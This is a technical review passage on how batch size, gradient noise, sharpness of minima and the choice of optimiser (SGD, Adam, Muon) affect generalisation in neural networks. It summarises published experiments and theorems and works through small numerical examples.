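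Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two settings on images and text. For images, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of five million images resembling CIFAR-10. For text, they trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on web text. The repeated-data runs used 50,000 of the images and about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text. They compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates, so larger batches had the advantage of processing more examples.

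With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. With fresh data, large batches were better throughout. A ConvNeXt network on ImageNet behaved the same way, though its "single-pass" runs were ten passes with randomly altered images. When Vyas and colleagues instead compared CIFAR-5m runs after equal numbers of examples, smaller batches did better because they allowed more updates, so their advantage with fresh data was computational.

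Vyas and colleagues propose that, with fresh data, SGD noisily follows a "golden path", the path that noiseless gradient descent would take. To test this, they increased GPT-2-small's batch size from 64 to 512 partway through training. The loss dropped quickly and then followed the curve of a model trained with the larger batch from the start, shifted in time. If small batches had led to a different valley, reducing the noise should not have had this effect.

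Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also compared the predicted probabilities on test data. After the noise was reduced, the model differed from a large-batch model at the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random starts differed from each other. This rules out a large effect of noise on the learned function, but not one smaller than the variation between random starts. Regularisation can still help with fresh data, since a little weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m.

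Language-model pretraining resembles the single-pass setting because large models are often trained on each text at most once. Recent work at larger scale also treats noise in pretraining mainly as a hindrance. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) measured gradient noise in language models with up to a billion parameters and found that it grew as they moved the weights away from their starting values. They therefore increased the batch size as the weights moved further during training. For the same number of tokens, this gave a lower validation loss than fixed small or large batches, with less than a tenth as many updates as small batches. The result is consistent with the golden path, but it does not test whether different batch sizes lead to the same function.

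However, batch size also changes the path of training, not just the random variation around it. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best optimiser for language-model pretraining changes with batch size, even after extensive tuning. In its experiments, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training left a gap in the loss. Keeping small-batch updates in only the sharpest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training. The paper attributes these results to the effect of noise and curvature on the speed of optimisation in each direction, so the results don't show that noise selects a solution that generalises better.

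Pretraining loss may also miss some effects of noise. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, find that batch size and Adam's momentum settings together affect sharpness even in single-pass pretraining. They cite evidence linking sharpness to how much a model forgets during later training and how much accuracy it loses when its weights are stored at lower precision. Two models with equal pretraining loss could therefore differ in both respects. They also note that a shortage of high-quality text is making repeated passes more useful, which would bring pretraining closer to the repeated-data setting where Vyas and colleagues found that small batches reached a lower test loss.

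## Whether flat solutions generalise better

Large steps prevent gradient descent from settling at sharp solutions, and persistent gradient noise lowers the trace of the Hessian. Either effect can explain good generalisation through flatness only if flat solutions predict new data better than sharp ones. Researchers have argued for three decades about whether they do.

### Precision and robustness

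The original argument concerns how precisely one has to specify the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays roughly constant. Inside such a region, rough values of the weights are good enough. Let Δᵢ be the amount by which weight i can change, while every other weight changes by up to its own Δ, without pushing the error above a chosen tolerance. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, describing them this precisely takes about

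−Σ log₂ Δᵢ bits

A weight with Δ = 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with Δ = 1/1024 takes 10. A network with 4,000 weights therefore takes 8,000 bits if it is flat and 40,000 if it is sharp. If the rounded networks still fit 50,000 training examples, the compression bound from the first section guarantees an error of at most about 24% for the flat network and 53% for the sharp one.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added this description length to the training loss. In one test they used 200 noisy examples, for which no classifier can have an error below 9.27%. In ten pairs of runs with the same starting weights, ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above this limit, and their method ended at most 0.25 points above. Their method also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the gain may come as much from the smaller network as from flatness in general.

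A second argument is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss. If a minimum with curvature S shifts by 0.1, the loss at the old weights rises by ½·S·0.1². The rise is 0.01 when S is 2 and 1 when S is 200. The argument assumes that the shift is about the same size at flat and sharp solutions, which is not guaranteed.

### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of a tenth of the training set. They let each weight w change by up to 0.001·(|w| + 1) and searched for the largest increase in the training loss. Their sharpness score is this increase as a percentage of one plus the original loss. The table gives averages over five runs, with the small-batch result first.

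| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch | Sharpness score, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% / 97.81% | 1.23 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% / 59.45% | 1.39 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% / 77.26% | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% / 87.26% | 8.68 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% / 46.45% | 29.9 / 259 |
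| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% / 57.81% | 12.8 / 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% throughout. The large-batch solutions were sharper and less accurate in every case, and Keskar and colleagues concluded that sharpness caused the lower accuracy. But batch size also affects the number of updates. On CIFAR-10, a batch of 256 allows about 20 times as many updates per epoch as a batch of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* reports that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, cites researchers who attributed the accuracy gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it completely in experiments by adjusting that number. Keskar and colleagues also found that remedies such as data augmentation narrowed the gap even though the solutions remained relatively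 sharp.

### Rescaling the layers

A more basic objection is that sharpness can change without any change in the function the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, use the fact that multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten therefore leaves the function the same.

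The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), trained on the single input x = 1 with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss. At a solution, the loss has curvature v² with respect to w and w² with respect to v, and its sharpness is v² + w².

| Weights (w, v) | Function | Curvature in w | Curvature in v | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
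| (10, 0.1) | ReLU(x) | 0.01 | 100 | 100.01 |

Both networks make the same prediction for every input, so they generalise equally well, yet one is 50 times as sharp. Rescaling by a factor of 1,000 instead of 10 raises the sharpness to about a million. In any two-layer ReLU network, rescaling by a factor of 10 divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by 100 and multiplies the second layer's block by 100. Every solution that generalises well therefore has an equivalent that is sharper than any given solution that generalises poorly. Under Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's notion of a large region, all solutions are equally flat, because the rescaled copies of each solution join up into a connected region of infinite volume.

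This example refutes the claim that a network must be flat to generalise, but it doesn't show that training ends at badly unbalanced weights. Rescaling also cannot make the example arbitrarily flat, since v² + w² is at least 2·v·w = 2. The stability bounds for functions of one input depend on this kind of lower limit on curvature, so they hold for every rescaling. Some other architectures have no such limit. With weight normalisation, which divides a weight vector by its length, making the vector ten times as long leaves the output unchanged and divides the curvature by a hundred. Even a solution that generalises badly can then be made arbitrarily flat in those weights.

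### Measures unaffected by rescaling

One reply is to limit each weight's change in proportion to its size. This gives adaptive sharpness, the largest increase in loss when every weight w changes by at most ρ·|w|. With ρ = 0.1, the output of either network in the table can rise from 1 to at most 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21, which raises the loss by 0.022 in both cases. If each weight could change by up to 0.1 regardless of its size, the loss could rise by 0.022 at (1, 1) and by 0.52 at (10, 0.1).

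Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error in larger models (*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, 2023). They used a rank correlation, which is +1 if the sharper of any two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower. They repeated the measurements with normalised outputs, so that greater confidence alone could not lower a classifier's sharpness.

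Their first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation was close to zero with normalised outputs and negative without normalisation. The second was 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not identify the versions with the lowest ImageNet error, and on images from different sources, such as sketches, the flatter versions did worse. The third was 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

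Many of the ImageNet models had not fitted their training data, so Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, flatter networks had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the researchers normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

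Adaptive sharpness tracked step size more consistently, with larger steps giving flatter networks. For ResNets trained from scratch, larger steps can also improve accuracy. In fine-tuning, they can damage the features learned in pretraining, which explains why flatter CLIP models did worse on unfamiliar images. Larger effects of augmentation or regularisation could still be hiding a small benefit of flatness in these groups. But the results make it hard to treat low sharpness as a general reason why large steps help.

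Whether flatter solutions generalise better also depends on how sharpness is measured. For diagonal linear networks with uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that a suitable average-case adaptive sharpness equals the l1 norm of the effective weights, and the worst-case version equals the l-infinity norm. The weights (0, 2.5) are therefore flatter than (5/3, 5/3) on the average-case measure but sharper on the worst-case one. The average-case measure suits problems where the rule to be learned is sparse, and the worst-case measure suits those where the rule uses all the inputs about equally, so no single measure of sharpness can predict generalisation on every dataset.

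### Training for flatness

Correlations can mislead in either direction, so an intervention is more informative. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, minimise the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Their method, SAM, approximates this with two gradients per update. With g the gradient at the current weights θ, it evaluates a second gradient a short way uphill and applies that one to θ:

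θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η·∇L(θ(t) + ρ·g/‖g‖)

Ordinary training ran for up to twice as many epochs as SAM, to compensate for SAM's extra gradient computation, and the comparisons use its best result. SAM reduced the test error of a WideResNet from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, the best error fell from 20.3% to 18.4%. The improvement was much larger when 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were noisy, with test accuracy rising from 26.2% to 77.9%. In a separate comparison, the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the end of training was about 24 without SAM and 1.0 with it.

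Because the data and architecture stayed the same, these experiments show that SAM improves generalisation on these tasks, but lower sharpness may not be the reason, since SAM changes the whole path of training. The bound that motivated the method also contains a term that grows with the norm of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that a solution generalises well just because its sharpness is low. Foret and colleagues also found that SAM works better when it searches for the worst direction separately for small groups of examples. Sharpness measured on such groups predicted generalisation better than sharpness measured on the full training set, which is the quantity in the bound. Without SAM, the WideResNet already classifies 96.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so ordinary training achieves most of the generalisation and explicit training for flatness adds to it.

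The runs by Galli and colleagues that stalled at the lowest possible sharpness give a reason not to seek flatness at every stage. Their training accuracy was no better than chance, and in at least one layer most of the units output almost exactly zero. Because these networks don't fit the training data, they don't contradict the claim about flat solutions, but they show that a network can lower its sharpness in ways unrelated to predicting well.

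### Flattest networks that memorise

Wen, Li and Ma, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, ask whether the flattest solutions always generalise. Their task is a parity problem where the input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden ReLU layer and fit all n training examples exactly. The measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian.

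For the squared error, the trace at such a solution is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training inputs. Suppose that only one hidden unit is active on an input, with activation h and output weight a. Since a·h must equal the label, which is ±1, the squared length is

a²·(d + 1) + h² ≥ 2·√(d + 1)

The d + 1 counts the d inputs and the bias. Wen and colleagues prove that the minimum is the same when several units are active. The trace is therefore at least 4·√(d + 1), or about 22.3 for d = 30.

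Two very different networks reach this minimum, once each unit has the right scale. One has four units of the form ReLU(±x1 ± x2 − 1). Each input activates exactly one of them, and the network gives the correct label everywhere. The other has one unit for each training example xᵢ:

ReLU(xᵢ·x − (d − 1))

The product xᵢ·x is d when x = xᵢ and at most d − 2 for any other input, so each unit responds to a single training example. This network fits the training set and outputs 0 for every unseen input. With d = 30 and 100 training examples, it fails on all but 100 of about a billion inputs. The trace cannot distinguish the two networks because it depends only on their behaviour at the training inputs. The stability results for data on a sphere allowed the same kind of memorisation.

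The memorising network needs the bias because, without one, a unit that is inactive on x is active on −x unless its input is exactly zero, so it cannot respond to just one example. Wen and colleagues prove that, without first-layer biases, every flattest network has an expected squared error of at most order d/n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to d, compared with order d² for a network in the kernel regime.

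They then used SAM to train such networks on 100 examples, one at a time, with d = 30. The network generalised perfectly without biases. Adding biases is a small change to the architecture, but with them SAM performed much worse on test data than gradient descent with weight decay, even though it found a flatter solution. Its test performance began to decline further after 4,000 epochs.

The flattest solutions of a third architecture, which uses a simplified form of layer normalisation, also include memorising networks, yet training with SAM produced networks that generalised almost perfectly. Flatness cannot explain why training reached these networks rather than the memorising ones, so some other bias of the training procedure must have contributed.

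### Language models with equal pretraining loss

The evidence for flatness looks better when memorisation isn't the issue. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, pretrained language models on unlimited artificial text. Because they knew the rules that generated the text, they could tell when a model had come close to the lowest possible loss. They then measured how useful the model's internal features were for other tasks.

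Liu and colleagues found that, among language models with nearly the same pretraining loss, those with a lower Hessian trace, meaning a flatter solution, were more accurate on downstream tasks. They trained two copies of a transformer with 235 million parameters on text from an artificial grammar, one of them with an extra objective designed to make its features less useful. Both reached a loss of 3.20, but the ordinary copy had a trace of 8.0 and 55.7% accuracy on one downstream task, while the other had a trace of 19.3 and 50.2% accuracy. Across models of increasing size at almost equal loss, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. Continuing to train after the loss had levelled off also lowered the trace and improved accuracy, by 1.6 points on the grammar text and 4.0 points on another artificial dataset.

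Liu and colleagues also explain why training would favour flat models here. Even a perfect language model cannot predict each word with certainty, so mini-batch noise persists at the minimum. The covariance of this noise is proportional to the Hessian, and small-step SGD drifts towards minima where the Hessian has a lower trace, without artificial label noise.

The theorem covers SGD, but the transformers were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The comparisons also show only correlation, since the extra objective, for instance, could have damaged the features and separately raised the trace. Still, these experiments show that pretraining loss doesn't determine how useful a model is for other tasks, and that flatness correlated with this usefulness on simplified text.

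### Solutions from larger datasets

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the flatness of all of them on the same small training set. On MNIST, for example, networks trained on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 images can all fit the set of 600. For each network, they moved away from the solution in 500 random directions to estimate the volume of the surrounding region where the loss on the small set stays below 0.1. They scaled these directions to the size of the weights so that rescaling the weights would affect the estimate less.

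On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained only on the small set had the largest volumes and generalised worst. Those trained on more data were sharper on the small set and far more accurate. The volume estimates are rough, because in a network with a million weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³²¹. But the small-set networks also tolerated larger random changes to their weights, so the result doesn't depend on the volume estimates alone.

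Other comparisons in the same work support a link between flatness and better generalisation. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training data, the networks usually had much smaller volumes on the original images, and they generalised worse. Adding about 3% was enough to make a noticeable difference. Volume also rose with test accuracy across networks trained with different batch sizes, in line with Keskar and colleagues' results.

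Fitting extra examples therefore tends to make a network sharper on the original ones whether the extra labels are right or wrong, but test error falls when the labels are right and rises when they are wrong. Fan and colleagues suggest that, for a given training set, flat solutions generalise better than most sharp ones, but that the best solutions are sharp and too rare for training to find. On this view, a preference for flatness can help training avoid many bad solutions but not find the best ones, and more data help by ruling out the flat solutions that generalise poorly.

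## The optimiser: how SGD, Adam and Muon reach different solutions

Most of the theory so far concerns gradient descent or SGD, but developers usually train large models with other optimisers. Adam has long been the default. Muon, introduced in 2024, often trains models faster than Adam, and DeepSeek used it for its V4 language model (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, *To Use or not to Use Muon*, 2026). Both optimisers rescale parts of the gradient before they update the weights, so they can reach solutions that gradient descent would not reach from the same initial weights.

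### Steepest descent under different norms

Changing the weights by a small amount Δ changes the loss by about g·Δ, where g is the gradient. Steepest descent takes the step up to a given size that makes g·Δ most negative, so the step depends on which norm is used to measure size.

With the l2 norm, it points directly against the gradient:

Δ = −η·g

This is gradient descent, whose steps also get longer as the gradient grows. With the l-infinity norm, only the largest change counts, so changing every other weight by the same amount costs nothing extra. The best step therefore moves every weight by η:

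Δ = −η·sign(g)

This method is sign descent. The spectral norm applies when the weights form a matrix, as they do in each layer of a network. The gradient is then also a matrix, G = U·Σ·Vᵀ, where U and V hold the output and input directions of its components and Σ holds their singular values. Only the largest singular value of the step counts, so the best step gives every component the same size:

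Δ = −η·U·Vᵀ

This is spectral descent.

Adam and Muon add memory to these rules. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average q of their squares:

m ← β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g

q ← β₂·q + (1 − β₂)·g²

w ← w − η·m/(√q + ε)

The stability constant ε prevents division by zero. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, m/√q equals g/|g|, and Adam becomes sign descent. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses this kind of simplification to show that several optimisers are forms of steepest descent under different norms. Muon averages the gradient matrices and then approximates U·Vᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which takes less computation than an exact decomposition. Without the averaging and the approximation, Muon is spectral descent.

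In the two-weight example, the gradient at zero is (−5, −10). Gradient descent moves the second weight twice as far as the first and ends at (1, 2). Sign descent adds η to both weights at each step, so they move along the line (c, c) and meet the line of solutions at (5/3, 5/3), the solution with the smallest l-infinity norm. The step size has to shrink towards the end, because steps of a fixed size would jump back and forth across the line of solutions. With several training examples, the signs can change during training, and this argument no longer identifies the solution. Still, the example shows that the optimiser can change the solution even in linear regression, where the step size and mini-batch noise cannot.

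Suppose the gradient for a matrix has two components, with strengths 10 and 1. The table shows how far each method moves the stronger component relative to the weaker one.

| Gradient matrix (rows) | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Spectral descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), (0, 1) | 10 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| (5.5, 4.5), (4.5, 5.5) | 10 to 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 to 1 |

The second matrix has the same strengths as the first, but its components point along (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead of the coordinate axes. All its entries are positive, so sign descent changes every weight by the same amount and leaves out the weaker component. Unlike gradient descent and spectral descent, sign descent depends on the coordinates in which the weights are written.

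### The margin each optimiser maximises

Soudry and colleagues stressed that their result on the largest l2 margin is specific to gradient descent and would change with Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam, applied to a linear classifier on separable data, approaches the largest l-infinity margin, meaning the largest minimum score when the weights are rescaled so that the biggest has size 1. The step sizes must shrink to zero, but their sum must be infinite. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves that Muon similarly maximises the margin under the spectral norm.

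Classifiers that maximise these margins can make opposite predictions. If the only training example is (1, 2) with label +1, the l2 margin is largest for weights in the direction (1, 2), and the l-infinity margin is largest for weights in the direction (1, 1). The first classifier gives the new input (2, −1.5) a score of −1 and the second gives it 0.5, so they assign it to different classes.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend these results beyond linear models.

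| Optimiser | Simplified form | Linear classifier | Smooth homogeneous network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | – | l2 | l2 |
| Adam | Sign descent | l-infinity | l-infinity |
| Muon | Spectral descent | Spectral norm | Largest spectral norm of any layer |

As in Lyu and Li's theorem for gradient descent, the network result guarantees only that the final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. It assumes that the task has two classes and that the network's output varies smoothly with its weights, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks but allows squared ReLU. The step size must fall quickly enough, but the sum of all the step sizes must still be infinite. The direction of the weights must also converge to one that classifies every training example correctly. Gronich and Vardi assume this convergence, which has been proved for gradient descent.

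For Adam, they also set ε to zero. In an earlier analysis that kept ε, Adam favoured the l2 margin, as gradient descent does. Both results are correct under their assumptions. The gradient shrinks towards zero as the loss does, so any fixed positive ε eventually exceeds √q. From then on, Adam divides every entry by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Gronich and Vardi argue that practical training stops long before this point, so the l-infinity result describes it better.

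An experiment tested the theory by training networks with one hidden layer to tell odd from even digits on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss reached 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest l2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) the largest l-infinity margins. The ranking was the same with ordinary ReLU units, which the theorem does not cover. These results confirm that the optimiser determines which margin grows, but they do not show which norm suits the data.

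Adam's result also depends on the batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) studies Adam with one example per step. In this setting, q averages the squared gradients of individual examples, which can differ greatly from the square of the average gradient, so the update no longer approximates the gradient's sign. This version of Adam provably reaches the largest l2 margin on some datasets, while on others the norm that defines the margin depends on the data. Signum reaches the largest l-infinity margin at any batch size.

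### Adam under label noise

The margin theorems describe classifiers whose weights grow forever. In regression with label noise, the weights instead drift slowly among solutions that fit, and SGD drifts towards a lower Hessian trace. In their work on Adam's form of sharpness, Li and colleagues derive the corresponding drift for Adam. Near a solution the gradient is almost pure noise, and the variance of its entry for weight j is proportional to Hⱼⱼ, the j-th diagonal entry of the Hessian. Adam's running average q settles at a multiple of Hⱼⱼ, so Adam divides its step for that weight by a multiple of √Hⱼⱼ. Where SGD follows the gradient of Σ Hⱼⱼ downhill, Adam follows

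Σ ∇Hⱼⱼ/√Hⱼⱼ = 2·∇(Σ √Hⱼⱼ)

along the surface of solutions, apart from further rescaling. Adam therefore lowers the sum of the square roots of the diagonal entries, tr(Diag(H)^(1/2)), where SGD lowers tr(H). Momentum has no effect on this preference.

The two measures favour different solutions in the diagonal network with wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and inputs of +1 or −1. Both are lowest when at least one of uᵢ and vᵢ is zero for each input. The trace is then 4·Σ|wᵢ|, and Adam's measure is 2·Σ√|wᵢ|. The trace is proportional to the l1 norm, which is the same for the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0). The sum of square roots is 2 for (1, 1) and 1.41 for (2, 0), so Adam's measure favours sparse weights more strongly.

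In the two-weight example, where the input is (1, 2), Adam's measure becomes

2·√|w1| + 4·√|w2|

Along the line of solutions between (0, 2.5) and (5, 0), this quantity is highest at (5/3, 5/3) and falls towards both ends. Lowering it from (1, 2) leads to (0, 2.5), whereas SGD drifts from the same point to (5, 0). Adam is more strongly biased towards sparse solutions than SGD, but unlike with SGD, the starting point affects which sparse solution it reaches.

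Li and colleagues tested sparse recovery with 10,000 inputs, only 50 of which the true rule used. Adam's test loss dropped to nearly zero at about 420 training examples, whereas SGD's fell more gradually as they added examples. They then replaced the square root in Adam's update with other powers. Even a small positive power produced the same sudden recovery, while a power of zero removes the rescaling by q and turns Adam into SGD with momentum. This is good evidence that the rescaling, not the momentum, causes the difference.

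The advantage disappears when the rule's simple structure doesn't correspond to individual weights. Li and colleagues also trained deep matrix factorisations of depth 2 and 5 with label noise to recover a low-rank matrix. Adam reached a lower value of its own measure than SGD did, but a higher trace and a higher test error. In these models, lowering the trace roughly lowers the nuclear norm, which favours low rank. Adam's measure treats the entries of each matrix separately, so it isn't connected to rank in this way.

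The theorem describes training with very small steps close to a smooth surface of solutions, and requires β₂ to approach 1 as the step size shrinks. It does not cover weight decay, which excludes AdamW, the version of Adam most often used for language models. As with SGD, the drift requires persistent noise.

### Strong and weak components at the same time

Gradient descent from a small initialisation learns the components of a matrix one by one, strongest first, while spectral descent learns them together. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, spectral descent increases each layer's singular values at the same constant rate. Each singular value of the product therefore grows as t² until it reaches its target μ, at time √μ.

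In the earlier example with targets of 4 and 1, both components have strength 1 at time 1, so the weaker one is complete. The stronger one is a quarter of the way to its target, which it reaches at time 2. Spectral descent never passes through the nearly rank-one solution that gradient flow reaches first. Skipping this stage makes it faster but removes the bias towards fitting the data with as few components as possible.

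Dragutinović and colleagues looked for cases where losing this preference harms generalisation. In their routing task, a network learns to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors. Each of the seven input formats and seven output formats has its own linear layer, and all of them share a 64 × 64 layer in the middle. Training pairs each input format with only two output formats, which covers 14 of the 49 possible pairs. The test uses the other 35, so it measures performance on new combinations of formats, not on new examples from the same source.

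SGD and spectral descent both fitted the training pairs perfectly. The SGD network also got the unseen pairs right, and its shared layer had a rank of about 4, the smallest that can represent the task. The network trained with spectral descent failed on the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank. It had memorised the training pairs separately instead of using one mapping for all of them.

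A small transformer behaved similarly. The researchers trained it to continue sequences that count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, and tested it on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it predicted these sequences nearly as well as those with steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did poorly. The SGD-trained model relied mainly on one of its attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the sequence, while the Muon-trained model used its heads more equally. This agrees with the researchers' theory for a simplified linear transformer, in which gradient flow from small initial weights learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns all of them at once.

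Neither optimiser was always better, however. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a single bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a position that gave away the digit. They then tested the trained convolutional network on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon, but Muon overtook SGD as the pixel became brighter. The researchers' explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger feature first, which helps when that feature is the shape of the digit and hurts when it is the pixel, while Muon learns both from the start. The comparison uses the best accuracy during training, and identifying when that occurs in practice would require some images without the pixel.

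These are small tasks designed to have a shared structure that a network could miss. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that the results do not establish what Muon does at larger scale, and that nobody yet knows how to train large language models stably with SGD. Making the network learn its weights in a set order improved Muon's results on unseen cases, which supports the idea that simultaneous learning causes the failure. Presenting the data in stages did not help.

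### When noise takes up one direction or many

The routing result concerns the path of training, whereas *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares the classifiers that gradient descent and spectral descent eventually approach. In the paper's model, each input is a matrix that combines a signal shared by its class with rank-one noise specific to that example. The noise doesn't help classify new examples, but a linear classifier can use it to memorise wrong labels.

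The researchers vary only the arrangement of this noise. They compare it to altering one pixel in each image of a dataset. In the collapsed arrangement, the altered pixel is always in the same column, so all the noise shares one singular direction. In the dispersed arrangement, it can be anywhere, and the noise from different examples occupies different directions.

One simulation used 100 training examples, flipped each label with probability 45%, and made the noise 125 times as strong as the signal. Spectral descent and gradient descent both fitted every label after a single step. After long training on collapsed noise, spectral descent classified new examples almost perfectly, while gradient descent was close to chance. With dispersed noise, gradient descent did much better than spectral descent.

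Collapsed noise adds up to a single component, however many examples there are. In gradient descent this component is much larger than the signal, but spectral descent makes them the same size. With the simulation's settings, the signal under spectral descent moves a new example's score by 1 towards the correct class, while the noise typically shifts it by only about 0.4.

Dispersed noise from 100 examples forms 100 components, and spectral descent gives each of them a size of 1. The signal, however, fades over long training. It raises the scores of correctly labelled examples and lowers those of mislabelled ones, so the loss puts more and more weight on the mislabelled examples until the two groups' effects on the signal component nearly cancel. Spectral descent turns any remaining imbalance into a full-sized step, but these steps go in both directions and mostly cancel over time. By the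 leading term in Braun and colleagues' theorem, the signal ends up with a size of only about 0.003 and contributes about that much to the score of a new example, while the noise typically shifts the score by about 0.0125.

After the first step, the signal still has size 1 and the classifier already fits every label, including the wrong ones. Stopping there gives a far lower test error than continuing. Unlike in Wu and colleagues' logistic regression, early stopping helps here even after interpolation, so interpolation does not cause the later rise in test error.

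The spectral margin theorem is not enough to predict these outcomes, because many classifiers can share the largest spectral margin. Braun and colleagues had to follow the training dynamics to find which one spectral descent approaches. Their results apply to full-batch training of a linear classifier on artificial data. They leave practical versions of Muon and non-linear models to future work.

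### Comparisons on standard networks

The idea that the optimiser affects generalisation became prominent in 2017, when Ashia Wilson and colleagues reported that adaptive methods such as Adam often train faster than SGD but can generalise worse. More recent comparisons suggest that which optimiser does better depends on the architecture. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026), Ruan, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer on ImageNet, and GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters on web text. They gave every optimiser the same number of epochs or tokens and tuned its step size separately. SGD produced better features than Adam for the ResNet, while Adam produced better ones for the vision transformer. They did not train the GPT-2 models with SGD because it works poorly for language models.

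Muon had the best average results for both image models on test images corrupted with noise, blur and similar effects, although SGD was slightly better on some types of corruption for the ResNet. The Muon-trained language models also predicted text with spelling errors better than the Adam-trained ones. To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze the image models and trained linear classifiers on their features for satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon's features matched or beat the others in all eight combinations of model and task. Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models with Adam on three sets of instructions, and those pretrained with Muon again had the lower loss.

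These results seem to contradict those from the routing task, where Muon failed to learn features that worked for unseen combinations. In both cases Muon spread information over more directions. The effective rank of the vision transformer's features, averaged over its layers, was 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam. A new classification task may need details that were of little use in pretraining, so features that retain many weak components can help. The routing task has one rule of rank 4, and any extra components allow the network to memorise. The two studies are therefore consistent if the benefit of a high rank depends on how many components the new task needs.

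Part of Muon's advantage could also come from its speed. Ruan and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of training, not at equal loss, so Muon may have reached a lower loss. They do prove that Muon reaches a larger average margin than Adam at equal loss, but only in a one-layer model with highly regular features. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared training runs at equal loss. Most of the effect of the step size disappeared, but changing the power of q in Adam's update still altered how updates were distributed among the weights, so at least this part of the optimiser's effect is more than a difference in speed.

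Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. They say the optimiser, like the architecture, effectively limits which functions a network can learn, so researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties. Changing the optimiser is especially useful for a large pretrained model, whose architecture is already fixed.

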